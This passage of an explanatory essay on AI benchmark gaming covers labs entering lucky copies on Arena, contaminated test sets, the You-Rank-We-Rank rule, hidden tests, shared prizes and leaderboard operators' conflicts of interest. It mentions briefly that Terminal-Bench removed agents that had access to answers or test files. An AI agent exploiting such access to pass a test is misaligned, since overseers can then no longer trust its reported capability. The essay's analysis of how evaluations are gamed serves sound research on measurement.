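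The second figure is an extrapolation. Chen and colleagues' training curves end at 3,000 steps, so the estimate assumes that the curves keep the same shape for well over a hundred times as long. The method might still work even if the estimate is far off, since a tenth of that training would still be much more than 18 steps.

An operator could give models less practice if first place weren't worth much, but it would have to guess how much first place is worth to each lab. It would also have to pay for the training. An earlier study of the method used 61 models and 24 benchmarks. A leaderboard of that size would need 1,464 training runs, and more whenever a lab released a model.

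Closed models are a bigger obstacle because the operator can't train them unless the lab provides a way. If the lab did the training itself, outsiders would have to trust that it used the right material for the right number of steps.

Giving every model the same practice problems also doesn't erase memorized answers, so if Alder's model has seen Ledger's answer key, its lead may shrink without disappearing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method blurs the difference between what a model can already do and how well it adapts during the evaluation.

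### Asking labs to rank their own models

On Arena, a lab can gain from luck by entering several copies of a model and benefiting from whichever one ranks highest. Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank that removes nearly all of this gain. Each lab has to rank its own models, and no model can score higher than one that its lab placed above it:

$$\check{R}_j = \min\{\hat{R}_k : k = j \text{ or the lab ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

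R̂ is the rating that Arena would normally calculate from the votes, and Ř is the corrected one.

When researchers entered two identical models on Arena in 2025, the luckier copy got a rating of 1,069. Normally a lab would benefit from that rating. Under the new rule, if the lab had put the other copy first, both would get that copy's lower rating. The lab would keep the 1,069 if it had put the luckier copy first, but it can't know in advance which copy that will be. On average, its best score is no higher than if it had entered one copy.

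The operator doesn't have to identify which models are copies. This is useful because a lab could disguise a copy with small changes, and a closed model's weights are secret.

In simulations based on Arena's ratings, extra copies gave almost no advantage under this rule. A few models in crowded parts of the ranking still rose by up to about two places, because adding a copy also changes which models each one is compared with. The corrected rankings were also closer to the true order, unless labs very often made mistakes in ranking their own models.

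Labs might also misreport their order on purpose. Suppose Alder has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one, and only the open one has a chance of leading a category. If Alder ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model would lower the open one's rank too, so Alder would rather put the open model first. The operator could prevent this by applying the rule separately within each category, though two models might then appear in different orders in different categories. It could also ignore a lab's ranking once there are enough votes to separate the models clearly.

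A lab that can enter models one at a time could defeat the rule by entering a copy, watching its score, and then adding another copy above it in the lab's ranking of its own models, repeating until one got lucky. To prevent this, an operator would need to restrict changes to that ranking after voting begins. Real leaderboards accept new models continually, and Hays and colleagues leave this case to future work.

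The rule also doesn't remove the advantage of testing versions that voters actually like more. Private testing could even make the rule work better, because a lab could use the results to rank its models correctly. As long as the public rating used only new votes, the lab would gain nothing from lucky votes in the private test.

### Hidden and refreshed tests

Keeping questions secret makes gaming harder. In the earlier two-lab example, making gaming four times as hard cut each lab's gamed points from 6.8 to 1.7 and left real improvement unchanged. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding a benchmark's questions and answers but publishing its design, including what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

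The SAT, the American college admissions test, works roughly this way. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Questions are harder to keep secret when testing AI because, while a student forgets most of them, someone testing a closed model usually has to send every question to the company that runs it. Birch could record all 400 Ledger problems the first time anyone tested its model, and those problems could end up in its next training set.

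Operators therefore have to replace hidden questions regularly. Scale AI also excludes models from its private leaderboards if their developers may already have seen the prompts. New questions cost money and make scores harder to compare. If Alder and Birch each took a different set of 400 problems, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2.8 points even if the sets were equally hard. Giving both the same new set would be better, but labs release models at different times.

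Operators can hide the scoring formula as well as the questions. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model in which an employer announces two possible sets of scoring weights but not which one it will use. If Ledger's operator said that either payroll or tax questions would count for 80% of the score, and revealed which only after testing, a lab that prepared only for tax would be taking a risk, so a cautious lab would prepare for both. In the model, hiding the choice can work better than any fully public scheme if the people being tested dislike risk and know more than the employer about their own strengths.

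Outsiders can't easily check a secret test. A test presented as measuring general intelligence might mostly measure coding, or its answer key might contain many errors that nobody notices. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by examining its problems and tests one by one. The operator of a secret test has to give that job to reviewers it trusts, and customers have to trust those reviewers too.

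Truong and colleagues see a good model in the face recognition tests that NIST, the US standards agency, has long run. NIST keeps its test images secret, often even after a round is over, but publishes its methods and detailed results. It is also a government body with no commercial stake in who wins.

### Ties and shared prizes

If two models' scores are too close to tell apart, a leaderboard operator could list the models as tied. This could remove much of the reward for gaining a point or two, if customers and journalists accept the tie.

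On Ledger, two scores have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If closer scores counted as ties, Alder (84%) and Birch (82%) would share first place, and Birch would no longer have a reason to spend $2 million on passing Alder. But a lab with 78% would be just outside the tied group and could join it by gaining half a point. Ties therefore move some of the temptation from the top of the table to the edge of the leading group. Alder might also try to reach 88% to hold first place alone.

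A related idea is to spread rewards over several places. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, showed that whether this increases effort depends on how luck is distributed. Giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort when noise is light-tailed, as in a bell curve, because very large strokes of luck are extremely rare. When noise is heavy-tailed, they are more common, and sharing the prize can produce more effort.

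Suppose ten equal labs compete for $60 million, and each score has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the winner takes everything, one more point is worth about $1.8 million to a lab. If the top five get $12 million each, that falls to about $0.9 million. Under the split prize, labs would game the benchmark less, but they would also do less to improve their models.

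If luck follows a power law, in which the chance of a result larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the luckiest lab is often so far ahead that a rival's extra point wouldn't change who came first. Lower places are more closely contested, so sharing the prize among five labs raises the value of a point by about 50%. If gaming and real improvement both add points, sharing the prize would increase both.

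The noise in scores on a 400-question test is close to a bell curve. Luck in research may have a heavier tail, because an occasional idea can put a lab far ahead. So sharing the prize is more likely to reduce last-minute test preparation, which happens when labs already know how good their models are, than to reduce gaming over a whole year of development.

A pass mark would make rank matter less. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) studied tournaments in which contestants must reach a minimum standard to win anything. For some kinds of heavy-tailed noise, the best scheme gives the same prize to everyone who passes. But labs just below the mark would have a strong reason to game the test. In one of the experiments on cheating, students with a fixed target overclaimed far more than students who competed with one another.

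A leaderboard operator can publish ties or a pass mark, but it can't control what labs gain from a high rank. If customers still choose the model listed first, marking it as tied will change little.

### What leaderboard operators have changed

Arena tightened its rules after Meta entered a customized version of Llama 4 in 2025. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, requires a lab to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, release the model within two weeks of the score appearing, and give Arena access for at least 30 days.

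These rules give labs less reason to customize a model for voters. Meta could previously show voters one version and give everyone else another. Now a lab that enters a chatty, heavily formatted model has to offer that same model to the public, and its users may dislike it.

The main penalty is removal until Arena can test the public version. That may be too weak if a lab gets much of the benefit in the first few days. Suppose that, in the evenly matched race, 40% of the value of first place arrives before anyone discovers the breach. Removal then deprives the lab of only the other 60%, and the detection rate needed to deter it rises from 30% to 50%. If the lab kept more than 70% of the value, even certain detection wouldn't deter it.

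The Decoder reported that the researchers who documented private testing on Arena had asked the site to keep every tested variant visible, limit how many a lab could enter at once, distribute battles more fairly and explain why it removed models. Arena did not adopt all of these changes, and it still allows private variants. Letting every lab test privately is fairer than letting only a few do so, but it most helps the labs that can afford to produce many variants.

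Private testing was already common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Measuring the effect of the new rules would require knowing how many variants each lab has tested since, and how far its first published rating fell as new votes came in.

Arena also changes its scoring methods. In October 2026 it redefined its measure of how reliably agents use the command line. The measure now counts failures per command, so a session without failures helps a model's score. According to Arena's changelog, many models moved as a result. Such changes can make preparing for a particular formula less useful, but they also let Arena affect which model ranks first.

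Operators of fixed tests have responded in other ways. Terminal-Bench removed two agents that had access to answers or test files. ARC Prize now labels scores from a lab's own software separately from scores on ARC Prize's standard setup. Labs can report both, and unfair comparisons are easier to spot. Neither change required inspecting a lab's training data.

### Operators that depend on the labs

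A leaderboard operator that earns money from labs may be reluctant to punish them. Arena began as a university project and became a company, as Contrary Research's *LMArena* describes. It now sells evaluations to some of the labs it ranks. It addressed its explanation of the new command-line score to both its community and its "customers".

Suppose Alder pays Ledger's operator $2 million a year and would leave if the operator removed Alder's model. An audit that found a breach would cost the operator that revenue plus the expense of the audit, while the benefits of an accurate ranking would go mostly to the people who use it. The operator also has to protect its reputation, because labs will pay less for a good result on a leaderboard that nobody trusts. This gives it more reason to act on scandals the public already knows about than to look for new ones.

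Wu and Bayer cite a study of more than three million vehicle emissions tests, which found that inspectors adjusted their behavior to the ethical norms of the organization they worked for. The study doesn't show that Arena favors its customers, and Arena publishes votes and methods, which makes some kinds of favoritism easier to detect.

Scale AI has a different conflict of interest because it runs private leaderboards and also sells training data to labs. Truong and colleagues warn that the data it sells may resemble its tests, which would give its clients an advantage even if no test questions leaked. Meta's large investment in the company gives rivals another reason to be suspicious.

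Funding can also affect who sees a benchmark's answers. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath and got most of its solutions. Money from a government or from many labs would reduce dependence on one company, though a group of labs might still prefer lenient rules.

Outside assessors have worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI since autumn 2026. With the right access, they might be able to check things a leaderboard operator can't, such as whether training data contains test questions, how many private variants a lab has, and which results it left out of its launch table. But their work appears to concern safety and the pace of AI development, and it isn't clear that either company has asked them to check benchmark claims.

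Even a quite limited check of this kind could be useful. If an assessor reported only that Alder had run 27 versions of its model on Ledger before publishing the best score, readers would know to subtract about 1 to 4 points for luck, depending on how similar the versions were.
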